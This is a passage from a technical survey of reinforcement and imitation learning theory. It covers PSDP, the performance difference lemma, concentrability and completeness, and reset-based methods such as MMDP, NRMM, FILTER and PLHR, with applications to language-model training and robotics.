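V keeps growing towards the start of the episode, so PSDP's policy waits at the first 95 junctions and drives through the last five. It loses 9.6 points out of 100, the smallest loss possible for any policy that cannot detect the signal. Waiting everywhere loses 9.8 points, and driving everywhere loses 57.5.

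A real learner has to estimate the averages that the table gives exactly. With five junctions left, the two actions differ by only 0.002 points, so telling them apart would take hundreds of thousands of rollouts. Choosing wrongly hardly matters in this example, because it loses only those 0.002 points. With 1,000 rollouts per junction, PSDP uses 100,000 rollouts and about 5 million steps to search a class of 2^100 sequences.

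### The performance difference lemma

PSDP practises at states that a good policy visits, although the learner may never get to those states by itself. The justification is an identity called the performance difference lemma. Let Q_h^π(s, a) be the expected remaining reward after taking action a in state s at step h and following π from then on. For any two policies π′ and π,

J(π′) − J(π) = sum over h = 1, …, H of E[ Q_h^π(s, π′(s)) − Q_h^π(s, π(s)) ],

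where the states s at step h are those that π′ visits.

The proof compares mixed policies in which π′ acts for the first h steps and π finishes the episode. Switching one step later changes only which policy acts at that step. The state at that step comes from π′, and π acts at every later step, so the change in value is exactly one term of the sum. The H changes add up to the difference in value between π′ and π.

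The lemma breaks down the loss of the policy that PSDP found by junction. At each of the first 95 junctions, the demonstrator gains 0.1 points on the 98% of signals that show "go", which comes to 9.31 points. At the last five, avoiding crashes gains it another 0.29 points, which brings the total to the 9.6 points above.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's argument for the uεH bound also moves a hand-over point, but there the learner acts first and the demonstrator finishes. Errors therefore count at the learner's states, and the demonstrator's skill at recovering limits the damage. In the performance difference lemma, the demonstrator acts first, so errors count at the demonstrator's states, which are the ones in the recordings. The learner then has to finish the episode with its own abilities, so a robot that stumbles gets no credit for a step that only a person could make.

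The lemma also shows why local improvement is enough. If the best action at the strong policy's states beats the learner's choice by at most e on average, then every term is at most e and the whole gap is at most eH. The strong policy need not be optimal or belong to Π.

### Concentrability and completeness

The reset distribution may supply the strong policy's states in the wrong proportions. If the strong policy is in some state in 30% of episodes and the reset distribution supplies it only 5% of the time, an error there counts six times as much in the real task as it did in practice. The largest such ratio is the coverage coefficient. Concentrability, written C, is the largest ratio over all policies in Π as well as all steps and states:

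C = max over π in Π, steps h and states s of d_h^π(s) / μ_h(s),

where d_h^π(s) is the probability that π is in state s at step h.

Concentrability can be much stricter than necessary. In the car example, C is infinite because policies that drive end up in wrecks and no practice rollout begins in one. But the proof of PSDP's guarantee uses only the ratio for the comparison policy. That ratio is 1 when the comparison policy is the demonstrator and practice begins at the demonstrator's states.

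The other condition, exact policy completeness, concerns the policy class Π. It holds if, for every policy π in Π and every step h, Π also contains a policy that takes the action with the highest Q_h^π in every state at that step. This is stronger than requiring Π to contain an optimal policy, because Π must also contain the best response to each of its bad policies. The car's class is not complete. Whatever the car does later, its best response is to wait on "stop" and drive on "go", at least at the last junction and at all those before the last few, and no policy in the class can do that.

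Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, give a short proof of PSDP's guarantee. With probability 1 − δ,

loss ≤ C·H·ε_stat + C·(sum over h of the completeness error at step h).

Here ε_stat is the error from estimating values with n rollouts per step, which is of order √(A·log(|Π|/δ)/n). The completeness error at step h is the policy completeness error introduced earlier, measured over μ_h for a learner that then follows the policies it has already selected. Under exact completeness, the completeness error is zero and PSDP needs a number of samples polynomial in C, A, H, 1/ε, log|Π| and log(1/δ).

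A polynomial bound can still be large. For C = 6, 100 steps, two actions, a million policies, δ = 0.05 and a loss of at most 0.1, the bound is about 1.2 billion rollouts per step, ignoring constants. This number grows with H², so doubling the number of steps quadruples the rollouts needed at each step. By contrast, each extra digit in the lock doubles the number of guesses needed.

An incomplete class does not necessarily cause a large loss either. In the car example, with exact averages and a ratio of 1, the completeness errors add up to 9.6 points, which is exactly what PSDP loses.

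Conservative Policy Iteration (CPI), from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), needs the same kind of reset distribution but uses one policy for the whole episode. Each round, it runs the current policy from the supplied states and searches Π for a policy that would choose better actions in the states visited. It then mixes in only a small share of the new policy, because a large change could lead to different states where the estimated improvement no longer holds. CPI stops when no policy in Π would improve the average Q by more than a chosen threshold. Its guarantee is similar to PSDP's and also requires completeness.

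### How a tiny error becomes a large one

Without completeness, PSDP can fail even if Π contains an optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show this with a two-step task. In one version, a robot fetches an item by making two moves, each left or right. It starts on the ground, but the reset distribution also includes a ledge that the robot can never reach.

| Step | State | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
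| 1 | Ground | To the empty shelf | To the full shelf |
| 1 | Ledge | To the full shelf | To the cabinet |
| 2 | Full shelf | Reward 1 | Reward 1.001 |
| 2 | Empty shelf | Reward 0 | Reward 0.001 |
| 2 | Cabinet | Reward 0 | Reward 1.002 |

Each policy in the class chooses one direction per step, regardless of the state. Moving right is optimal in every state, so the class contains an optimal policy. For the first step, resets place the robot on the ground a quarter of the time and on the ledge otherwise. For the second, they place it at the full and empty shelves equally often and never at the cabinet. Concentrability is 4, because without resets the robot always starts on the ground.

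PSDP chooses the second move before the first. Moving left earns 0.5 on average and moving right earns 0.501, so the learner chooses left about half the time unless it takes a very large number of samples. So far, this mistake has reduced the average reward by 0.001.

PSDP then selects the first move, given that the second will be left. From the ground, moving left leads to the empty shelf and earns 0, while moving right leads to the full shelf and earns 1. From the ledge, moving left earns 1 and moving right earns 0, because right leads to the cabinet, where moving left earns nothing. Moving left earns 0.75 on average and moving right earns 0.25, so PSDP selects left. In the real task, the robot starts on the ground, moves left twice and earns nothing, although moving right twice would have earned 1.001.

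A complete class would contain the first move "right from the ground, left from the ledge", which is the best response to the earlier mistake. The robot would then earn 1, and the mistake would have reduced its reward by only 0.001. More samples would also help in this task, but the advantage of 0.001 could be made arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of samples is enough for every version of the task.

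CPI fails on the same task even without bad luck. Suppose it starts with the policy that always moves left. Switching the second move gains about 0.001 and switching the first loses half a point, so CPI stops immediately if its threshold is above about 0.001.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the unreachable ledge somewhat unnatural, and also analyse reset distributions that some mixture of policies in Π could produce. With such a distribution and an optimal policy in the class, PSDP eventually finds a good policy, but it can need on the order of C^H samples. The same kind of bound holds if the reset distribution covers every state that can follow any other state. They measure this coverage by pushforward concentrability, C_push, the largest ratio of the probability of moving to a state from some earlier state and action to the probability that the reset distribution supplies that state.

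They also prove that this exponential growth can occur, at least if the selection at each step may return any policy within ε_stat of the best. In their construction, the right action at the last step is better by exactly this tolerance, so PSDP may miss it. If it does, the last-step state where that action matters looks worthless. One step earlier, most practice begins in a state where the right action leads to that last-step state. The wrong action therefore looks better by more than the tolerance, and PSDP would choose it even with perfect estimates. The error grows again at every earlier step. With six steps, C_push = 25 and ε_stat = 10⁻⁶, their formulas imply that the best policy earns 0.192 and PSDP at most 0.019. The loss is about 170,000 times the original error, compared with about 2,400 times for four steps.

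The algorithms cause these failures, since the tasks have few states and other methods solve them with a polynomial number of samples. It is an open problem whether some other method could always succeed with a good reset distribution and a policy class that contains an optimal policy but is not complete.

### When the class is arbitrary

If Π need not contain an optimal policy at all, the difficulty applies to every algorithm. Krishnamurthy and colleagues construct classes of 2^H policies and reset distributions with a concentrability of only 6 for which finding a policy within 1/16 of the best takes a number of samples exponential in H. (The theorem covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the class.)

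The construction is a combination lock with hidden states. The learner sees an observation it has never seen before at every step, so it cannot tell which hidden state it is in. In the paper's simplified account, the reset distribution supplies a good state a quarter of the time, a distractor a quarter of the time and a bad state half the time. From the good state, entering the rest of the code correctly gives a reward of 1, and getting only the last digit wrong gives 0. From the distractor, these rewards are swapped. Any mistake before the last digit leads to the bad state, where the reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

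A learner that enters the right code from the supplied states earns 1 from good states, 0 from distractors and one half on average from bad states, for an overall average of one half. If only the last digit is wrong, it earns 0 from good states and 1 from distractors, so the overall average is still one half. Any other sequence ends in a coin toss, which also averages one half. The learner therefore gets no information about the code by practicing from the supplied states and has to guess it from the real start.

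A recorded episode by a demonstrator who knows the code would reveal the whole code. The theorem shows that broad coverage cannot replace such an episode, because a distribution that includes every useful state can also include states that cancel out the information from the useful ones.

PSDP's guarantee also depends on the supplied starting states. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give the learner a complete class and a simulator that it can query at any state and action. In their tasks, a reset distribution with a concentrability of 2 exists, but the learner is not given it and still needs exponentially many samples. This is because good hidden states produce 2^H different observations, while bad ones produce 2^(2H). For H = 20 steps, that is about a million against a trillion, so a learner that queries the simulator at random almost never hits a good state. Value-based methods can avoid this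 problem under a stronger assumption. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) showed that resets to previously seen states are enough if the learner also has a class of value functions that contains the optimal one.

### Asking the demonstrator for values

A demonstrator could offer more than starting states. Suppose the learner can query any state and action and receive the exact value Q that the demonstrator would obtain from there, which is far more than a human could usually provide. If the demonstrator's policy is in Π, these queries are enough to solve the problem. Li (2025) shows in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the known method AggreVaTe then needs on the order of H²·log(|Π|/δ)/ε² episodes and A times as many queries.

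If the demonstrator is outside Π, such queries may not help. Jia and colleagues proved a lower bound for this case, and Li states a version informally and sketches the proof. For any number K up to 2^H, there is a class of K policies for which a learner needs on the order of K simulator samples or K queries to get within 1/4 of the demonstrator's value, even though the best policy in the class matches that value exactly.

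In the construction, the first H − 2 actions lead down a tree in which each sequence of actions reaches a different state. At one of the bottom states, the right action earns 1. From every other bottom state, the episode continues to a random one of about 2^H final states, each with its own correct action, which earns 1. The demonstrator knows all of these actions. The learner's policies are fixed sequences of actions, so they are right about half the time on the final states.

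The learner gets a value of 1 for every action it queries in the early steps. These values are correct for the demonstrator, which can recover from any early mistake and still earn the full reward. They don't help the learner choose an action, because it can earn the full reward only by going through the special state. With 30 steps, the learner may have to search among about 500 million action sequences.

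Therefore, no method that uses a modest number of samples and queries can be guaranteed to lose at most ε more than the best policy in the class. The ρ-estimator's guarantee still holds because it measures misspecification by the distance between whole episodes. If the demonstrator goes through an ordinary state at the bottom of the tree, that distance is large for every policy in Π and the guarantee is vacuous.

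Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite this lower bound to show why inverse reinforcement learning is hard without assumptions on Π. If the demonstrator happens to pass through the special state, a single recorded episode reveals the sequence the learner needs. Otherwise, the recorded states and actions give no information about the special state, and the search takes as long as before.

### Returning to the same state

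Krishnamurthy and colleagues do have a positive result for arbitrary policy classes, but their algorithm, Policy Learning for Hybrid Resets (PLHR), needs both a reset distribution and the ability to return to any state it has already seen. Neither is enough alone. In the lock with distractors, a learner that can return to states could quickly tell whether an observation at the last step came from a good state or a distractor by trying both actions from it.

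PLHR works for Block MDPs, which are environments where a small number of hidden states determines everything that happens and each observation can come from only one hidden state. The learner doesn't have to know which one. PLHR also requires the reset distribution to have a small C_push, which is a stronger condition than small concentrability.

The algorithm builds what Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a policy emulator, a small artificial environment in which every policy in Π has almost the same value as in the real one. It does so from the last step backwards:

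1. It samples observations from the reset distribution to serve as the emulator's states, and estimates their rewards.
2. For each of these states and each action, it samples the observations that follow in the real environment. To find out which emulator states they resemble, it runs a set of test policies from each new observation and compares the rewards with the emulator's predictions. Each test policy is one on which two emulator states differ most.
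3. Before moving to an earlier step, it checks the new test policies against real rollouts. If a prediction is wrong, it corrects the faulty transition, which may lie at a later step, and resumes from there.

The check in the third step prevents the error growth that ruins PSDP. Without it, an error could double at every step. When the emulator is finished, the algorithm returns the policy in Π that has the highest value in the emulator.

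PLHR needs on the order of C_push⁴·S²⁴·A³⁰·H³⁹/ε¹⁸ samples, times logarithmic factors, where S now counts hidden states. For two hidden states, two actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, this is more than 10^73. Playing random actions would need about 100,000·log|Π| episodes for the same task. PLHR shows that completeness is not a fundamental requirement in Block MDPs, but nobody could run it with this many samples. A simplified version needs about 10^9 samples in an easier setting, where the hidden dynamics are deterministic and the learner can also request observations from any hidden state.

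| Access besides ordinary episodes | Policy class | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator for any state and action | Complete | Exponential for some tasks, even if a good reset distribution exists |
| Good reset distribution | Complete | Polynomial, with PSDP or CPI |
| Good reset distribution | Contains an optimal policy | PSDP and CPI can fail; open for other methods |
| Good reset distribution | Arbitrary | Exponential for some tasks |
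| Reset distribution with small C_push, and return to any seen state | Arbitrary | Polynomial in Block MDPs, with PLHR |

### Search without a reward

All of these procedures use rewards that the learner observes, and PSDP cannot compare two actions without them. An imitation learner therefore has to get its reward from another source. The results are theorems about sample counts, with no experiments on human or trained demonstrators.

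The game form of inverse reinforcement learning supplies a reward for policy search. In the algorithm that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse, the reward player moves first in each round, choosing a reward in response to all the learner's policies so far. PSDP then trains a new policy under that reward, starting its rollouts at states from the demonstrations. Two earlier methods, MMDP and NRMM, similarly combine a learned reward with the demonstrator's states.

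The performance difference lemma carries over unchanged, because it holds for any reward and any pair of policies. If the demonstrator is the strong policy and recordings are unlimited, the coverage coefficient is 1, whether or not the demonstrator is in Π. The completeness condition is more demanding, because PSDP faces many rewards during training and the completeness error has to be small for all of them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this reward-agnostic policy completeness. The amount of interaction also grows with the number of rounds, since each round needs its own search. Finally, the environment must be resettable to recorded states, which is easy in most simulators and often impossible on a real robot.

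The example of the robot and the ledge shows what can still go wrong. Suppose the task has an earlier step at which the demonstrator can jump onto the ledge, and does so in three quarters of its episodes. It then moves left from the ledge or right from the ground, and reaches the full shelf either way. The robot cannot jump. If it practises from the demonstrator's states under the rewards in the table, PSDP trains the second move only at the full shelf, where left and right differ by 0.001, and may well select left. It then selects left for the first move too, because that is the correct move from the ledge. The robot, which is always on the ground, arrives at the empty shelf. The unreachable state looked artificial in the reinforcement learning example, but here it arises because the demonstrator can jump and the robot cannot.

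## Resetting the learner to the demonstrator's states: MMDP, NRMM and FILTER

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) introduced MMDP and NRMM, which combine a learned reward with practice that starts from the demonstrator's states. It also proposed FILTER, which mixes these starting states with ordinary ones.

### The cost of searching from the real start

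Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning begins every episode at the task's starting state. Each time the reward player changes the reward, the learner has to solve a new reinforcement learning problem from that state. Swamy and colleagues use a tree to show how slow this can be. At each of H steps the learner chooses one of |A| branches, so the tree has |A|^H leaves. The demonstrator always takes the leftmost branch. Every reward function in the class R is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else.

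As with the combination lock, the learner cannot tell along the way which path leads to reward. To get even half of the demonstrator's reward, it needs on the order of |A|^H interactions. Some versions of the algorithm train the learner on the average of all past rewards, but this does not help, because several leaves may then have different rewards and the learner still has to visit them all to find the best one.

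Behaviour cloning would copy the leftmost path from a single recorded episode. The search has exponential complexity because it does not use that recording.

### MMDP: one policy per step

MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) adds a reward player to PSDP. Like PSDP, it works backwards through the time steps, collecting rollouts that start at each step t from states the demonstrator visited at that step. The reward player looks for the reward function under which the demonstrator's action at step t most outscores the learner's, counting all reward earned until the end of the episode. The learner then selects the policy for step t that minimizes this worst-case lead.

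In this comparison, the learner's own later policies finish the episode after either action. The error ε_t is the demonstrator's remaining advantage over the learner at step t, divided by H. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is a sum of H terms, each at most H·ε_t. The loss is at most ε̄H², where ε̄ is the average of the H errors.

To bring ε_t below a target ε with probability 1 − δ, MMDP needs at most on the order of

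log(|Π||R|/δ) · H³|A|²/ε²

environment steps. The logarithm is there because the estimates have to be accurate for every pair of policy and reward. A random action matches a given policy's choice once in |A| tries, so the estimator multiplies the matching rollouts by |A|. Estimating totals of size H|A| takes about (H|A|)²/ε² rollouts, each up to H steps long. This is probably too pessimistic by a factor of H², since the proof uses the range of the totals before dividing them by H, while ε_t is the error after the division.

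For a tree with 100 steps and two branches at each step, |Π| and |R| are both 2^100. With δ = 0.05 and constants left out, the costs are:

| Procedure | Environment steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | about 10^30 |
| MMDP, one policy, ε = 0.1 | about 6 × 10^10 |
| MMDP, all 100 policies, ε = 0.1 | about 6 × 10^12 |
| MMDP, all 100 policies, ε = 0.00005 | about 2 × 10^19 |

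The last row is the fair comparison. With ε = 0.1 the loss bound is 1,000 points, which guarantees nothing, and the learner needs ε = 0.00005 to be sure of losing no more than half a point. At that accuracy MMDP still needs tens of billions of times fewer steps than ordinary search, but 10^19 steps is far more than any simulator can run. On short tasks the formula doesn't show any reduction in steps. A tree with 20 steps has about a million leaves, while the bound for a single MMDP policy is about 100 million steps even at ε = 0.1.

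### NRMM: one policy for the whole episode

Learning a separate policy for each of 1,000 steps is impractical, so NRMM (No-Regret Moment Matching) trains one policy over many rounds. In each round, it samples states that the demonstrator visited at randomly chosen steps. From each state, the learner takes a random action, then follows the previous round's policy to the end of the episode. The reward player chooses the reward that best separates the demonstrator's episodes from the learner's, and NRMM uses that reward to score each practice rollout. It then trains a new policy to choose the actions with the highest scores in the data from all rounds so far, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

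Training on the whole history makes this a no-regret procedure, meaning the policies' average performance approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. Each round has the same complexity bound as one step of MMDP, but the number of rounds needed depends on the problem. The average error often falls as 1/√N over N rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

The reward player does better with whole episodes from the real start than with rollouts that begin partway through, because its estimates have lower variance. Swamy and colleagues compare the two variances. If the rewards at different steps are independent, each with variance σ², the variance over 100 steps is 200σ² with whole episodes and 9,900σ² with partial ones. NRMM therefore needs some ordinary rollouts as well as those that start from the demonstrator's states.

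Both algorithms also have a version in which the reward player moves first and the learner runs a complete local search against that reward. Whether this version works is less obvious, and an earlier draft of the paper concluded that it did not. The demonstrator may do badly under the chosen reward, and a search that starts from the demonstrator's states is guaranteed only to do about as well as the demonstrator. For example, if the reward player rewards the car only for waiting, the best response is to wait at all 100 junctions and score 100 points, while the demonstrator scores about 2.

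It is enough for the learner to roughly match the demonstrator under the reward it faces in each round. Its average gap to the demonstrator over the rounds is then small. A no-regret reward player does almost as well on average as it could have with any fixed reward, including the true one. The learner's average gap under the true reward therefore cannot be much larger than its average gap under the rewards the reward player chose.

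### What resets do to the horizon

NRMM has the same ε̄H² guarantee as MMDP, and Swamy and colleagues prove that neither bound can be improved in general. Their example is CLIFF, a toy environment with an inescapable state. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the learner loses a point at each step once it has fallen. If it falls at the first step with probability 2% and otherwise acts perfectly, it loses about 2 points on average. Under MMDP, the error is 0.02 at the first step and zero at the other 99, so the average error ε̄ is 0.0002. The average is the same under NRMM, because only one practice rollout in 100 begins at the first step. For both methods, ε̄H² is 2, which matches the actual loss.

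If every rollout began at the real start, the measured error of this policy would be 0.02, and a bound linear in the horizon would also give 2 points. The resets change only how visible the flaw is during training, since the policy and its loss are the same either way. Suppose an engineer stops training once the measured error falls below 0.001. The learner can lose at most 0.1 points if it practiced from the real start, but it can still lose 10 if it practiced from the demonstrator's states.

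Resets remove the burden of exploration, but errors can still compound in the worst case. Behaviour cloning has a bound of the same form and needs no interaction with the environment, so it is fair to ask what benefit the extra interaction brings.

Swamy and colleagues answer with an example on a grid of three rows. At each step the learner can move up, move down or stay put, and it earns a point for being in either of the top two rows. The demonstrator always stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 moves down with probability 2%, and its later policies never change row. If the policy for step 1 copies the demonstrator, the learner starts step 2 in the middle row and has a 2% chance of spending the rest of the episode in the bottom row, which lowers its expected score by about 2 points over 100 steps. If it instead moves up at step 1, moving down at step 2 only returns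 it to the middle row, and it loses no points.

Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's recorded action at step 1. MMDP selects the step 2 policy first and includes that policy's slip in its rollouts, so it can find that moving up is safer. The same reasoning applies when the policy slips because the policy class contains nothing better, as with the car that waits everywhere to avoid a crash.

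Rollouts alone are not sufficient, though. The demonstrator never visits the top row, so the recordings don't show whether that row is good. MMDP moves up only if every reward in R is the same in the top two rows. If R also contains a reward that is positive only in the middle row, moving up loses nearly all of that reward, and MMDP copies the demonstrator. The designer of R therefore has to know in advance which departures from the demonstrations are harmless.

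### FILTER: mixing two kinds of start

FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) combines practice from the real start, which reveals mistakes made early in a rollout, with practice from the demonstrator's states, which avoids the long search. Each practice rollout begins at a state from the demonstrations with probability α, and otherwise at a state the learner reached itself. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 is essentially ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. One can hold α at a value such as 0.5, or lower it from 1 to 0 during training so that the learner first finds a reasonable policy quickly and then corrects those early mistakes.

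The guarantee is that at least one of the policies found during training loses no more than

min(ε̄H², ε̄_RL·H),

where ε̄ is the average error at the demonstrator's states and ε̄_RL is the average worst-case gap from the real start, divided by H. This is weaker than it looks. Multiplying ε̄_RL by H gives back the average worst-case gap itself, so the second term says only that the true gap of some policy is no larger than that. For the learner that falls off the cliff, both terms equal 2.

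The bound also takes the two errors as given and does not show how α affects them. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that proving more is difficult, because good performance on a mixture of two distributions does not easily translate into good performance on either. Training measures errors relative to a comparison policy, so if the learner beats that policy by 0.3 on one half of its practice and trails it by 0.3 on the other, its average error is zero. Known ways of converting between distributions give vacuous bounds for flexible models such as neural networks. Swamy and colleagues suggest that it might help to train two reward players, one for each kind of start, and use the more pessimistic one.

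| Method | Practice begins at | Worst-case interaction | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning | The real start | Order \|A\|^H | ε̄_RL·H |
| MMDP | The demonstrator's states, last step first | Order H³\|A\|²/ε² for each of H policies | ε̄H² |
| NRMM | The demonstrator's states, random steps | Order H³\|A\|²/ε² per round | ε̄H² |
| FILTER | A mixture set by α | No bound proved | The smaller of the two |

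### The demonstrator is assumed to be in the class

The analysis assumes that Π contains the demonstrator's policy. According to a footnote, dropping this assumption would give "the analogous agnostic bounds", but the paper doesn't derive them. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say the analysis also assumes unlimited demonstrations.

The claim in the footnote is plausible. MMDP's loss bound needs no change, but enough interaction is no longer guaranteed to make ε̄ small. In the car example with crashes, if R contains only the true reward, no policy that ignores the officer can bring ε̄ below 0.00096. At that value, ε̄H² over 100 junctions is 9.6 points, exactly the amount PSDP's policy lost.

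For NRMM, the proof replaces the demonstrator with the best single policy in Π for the data collected. This step is valid only if that policy scores at least as well as the demonstrator on the same data, which realizability guarantees. Otherwise the bound needs an extra term for the shortfall, so the agnostic versions contain an error that interaction cannot reduce. Swamy and colleagues do not estimate its size.

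### Experiments with trained demonstrators

Swamy and colleagues tested FILTER on five simulated tasks. Three were locomotion tasks in the PyBullet simulator (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah), with 25 demonstrations per task from policies trained by reinforcement learning. With that much data, plain behaviour cloning already matches the demonstrator. They made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, while the demonstrations contained no such noise.

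The other two tasks were versions of AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot must find its way through a large maze. Here the demonstrations came from a public dataset, and there was no action noise.

They compared two variants of FILTER with behaviour cloning and the same game-playing algorithm without resets, which is a considerably improved version of the standard method GAIL. They left out MMDP because the tasks can last 1,000 steps. Over 10 runs per task, both variants of FILTER found strong policies with markedly fewer interactions than the version without resets on four of the five tasks.

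In locomotion, α = 0.5 worked better than α = 1, and gradually lowering α was no better than keeping it fixed. In AntMaze, α = 1 worked best, which makes the method NRMM. Swamy and colleagues suggest that a walking robot can easily learn to reach the demonstrator's states, whereas finding the way through a maze is hard without expert resets. They recommend a higher α where exploration is harder. This rule of thumb is sensible, but it rests on two groups of tasks that also differed in noise, data and training algorithm.

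The plots overstate the saving in total interaction because they count only the steps used to improve the policy. For every 5,000 of those steps, the reward player also used four whole episodes, or up to 4,000 more steps. Swamy and colleagues collected the same extra episodes for the version without resets to keep the comparison even, but an ordinary implementation of that version could have reused its practice episodes instead.

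These experiments provide little evidence about misspecification. In the locomotion tasks, the demonstrator and the learner had the same network architecture, so the learner could represent the demonstrator's policy. Action noise in the environment, rather than the policy class, would prevent even a perfect copy from reproducing the demonstrator's movements.

### Resetting a text

Resets to recorded states are also useful outside imitation learning. In *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025) found that a few demonstrations and a simulator that can be reset to any state can speed up ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the choice of starting states matters.

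Language models are even easier to reset, because the state is just the text so far. An engineer gives the model the first part of a recorded answer and lets it write the rest. Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, applied this to training on human preferences. Their method, DR-PO, cuts each recorded answer at a random point and scores the model's completed version with a reward model fitted to people's choices between answers. The starting states play the same role as in NRMM, but the reward does not come from an imitation game.

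On a task of summarising Reddit posts, they reset a model with 2.8 billion parameters to partial summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the human ones 70.2% of the time, against 62.3% for PPO, a standard algorithm that always starts from the prompt. They also varied the share of answers that began with a reset, which corresponds to FILTER's α:

| Share of resets | Win rate |
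|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 60.7% |
| 0.25 | 61.7% |
| 0.5 | 66.5% |
| 0.75 | 64.3% |
| 1 | 68.5% |

The win rate generally rises with the share of resets, but each row comes from a single training run and about 600 summaries. Sampling error alone is around two percentage points, so the order of the middle rows is unreliable. The theory behind DR-PO assumes that its classes of reward and value functions contain the correct ones, and Chang and colleagues leave misspecification to future work.

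A more recent method applies resets to mathematics problems that a model almost never solves. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected one correct solution for each of 1,000 problems, mostly by sampling the model until it succeeded. They cut each solution at three points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained the model by reinforcement learning on the 3,000 partly solved problems and the 1,000 original ones. Three quarters of the problems were therefore partly solved, which is like an α of 0.75. Including the compute used to collect the solutions, the method was about twice as compute-efficient as training on the full solutions and then applying reinforcement learning.

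Setlur and colleagues prove an exponential worst-case advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning, for the same reason that a combination lock is easy to solve when you start near the end. The proof assumes that some optimal policy in the class reproduces the recorded solutions exactly, which is reasonable when the model wrote the solutions itself. The method worked about equally well with solutions from a different family of models, where the assumption is less likely to hold.

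*When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) points out that a model trained to complete partial answers may learn to continue from a demonstrator's text without learning to get that far by itself. Setlur and colleagues have some evidence against this. When they trained only on partly solved problems, accuracy on the original problems also rose, although more slowly if the supplied parts were very long. Their theory does not explain this transfer, which depends on the network using the same parameters for both kinds of problem.

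*MOER* (2026) deals with the risk by shortening the supplied text during training, much as FILTER can lower α. As training went on, the accuracy gap between aided and unaided answers closed, partly because a shorter text gives less help.

### Resetting a robot

On a physical robot, someone has to reset the scene by hand. In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning in simulation to train two large pretrained robot models on 16 tasks of moving an object onto a plate or similar target, and varied how often the scene returned to a starting layout. With a reset every 80 steps, both models reached a success rate of 65%. The rates fell to 37% and 25% with a reset every 320 steps, and to 0% and 2% with one every 2,560 steps. Once objects had drifted out of reach, the robot learned nothing from the remaining practice.

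Resets that took less work recovered part of the lost performance. Returning only the arm to its usual position, which a robot can do without help, raised one model's success rate by 25 percentage points at the 320-step interval. Resetting the scene whenever an object was out of reach raised it from 14% to 64% at the longest interval. All of these are resets to the beginning of a task. FILTER also needs states from the middle of a demonstration, such as a cup already in the gripper and moving, which are even harder to recreate.

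When resets are impossible, Chang and colleagues suggest running an existing policy for the first part of the episode and then letting the learner take over. A robot could use a behaviour-cloned policy for this. Each practice rollout then needs extra steps at the beginning, and a cloned policy that cannot copy the demonstrator may never reach the demonstrator's states.

The other option is to practice only in simulation. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a pipeline for assembly tasks. A policy with access to the simulator's full state learns from many starting points, some with the object already grasped or near its goal. A second policy then learns to imitate the first from camera images. This avoids physical resets, but the second stage has the mismatch that Song and colleagues studied.

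Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Matched Motion Priors*, offer a direct comparison of starting states, with a demonstrator whose body differs from the learner's. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid to walk from one motion-capture clip of a person, adapted to the robot's joints. In one condition, each episode began at a state from the clip. In the other, the robot began standing still in its default pose. They ran six ways of computing the imitation reward, each for 50 million steps, and then tested every policy in 1,024 episodes. Three of the six show the range of results:

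| Reward | Speed, starts from the clip | Speed, starts from standing | Falls, clip / standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matched (their method) | 0.727 m/s | 0.338 m/s | 0 / 129 |
| Without flow matching (values only) | 0.776 m/s | 0.047 m/s | 0 / 315 |
| Adversarial (AMP) | 0.478 m/s | 0.000 m/s | 3 / 0 |

AMP trains a classifier to distinguish the robot's motion from the demonstration, which makes it the closest of the six rewards to the game in FILTER. With AMP, the robot learned to walk when it started from the clip but only to stand still when it started from standing, which explains why it never fell from the standing start. None of the six rewards produced faster walking from the standing start than from the clip, and the choice of reward mattered much more with the standing start.

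This fits the idea that starting from demonstrated states makes the search easier, but the study covers one clip and one training run per condition. Zou and colleagues also tested each policy from the same kind of start it had trained on, so the robots that trained from the clip began every test in mid-stride. Their faster speeds do not show that they could start walking from a standstill.

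## Resets beyond the demonstrator's states: GUITAR

If the policy class contains the demonstrator, at least one policy in it visits exactly the recorded states, so practising from those states is always relevant. Under misspecification, there may be no such policy, and the recorded states may be the wrong place to practise. For example, a robot that practises only from the middle of a recorded stride may never learn to get into that stride.

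### Two ways an expert reset can fail

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe two problems. The first is that the learner may be unable to reach a recorded state. A humanoid might be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point, for example, but not get there. Practice at such a state is wasted at best, and it can also do harm. The earlier robot that could not jump onto the ledge did worse because it chose its moves to suit a place it would never reach.

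The learner may also reach a recorded state but be unable to continue as the demonstrator would. For example, a robot arm without a sense of touch can bring a peg close to a hole but may not be able to insert it as a person does.

For example, suppose two roads lead to a town. The demonstrator always takes the mountain road, where it feels the tyres slip at a hairpin bend, corrects in time and earns 1 point. The learner cannot feel the slip and gets round the bend on only 60% of attempts. The valley road has no such bend, but it has a fork. The left branch is a slower route to the town and earns 0.9 points, while the right branch is a dead end and earns nothing.

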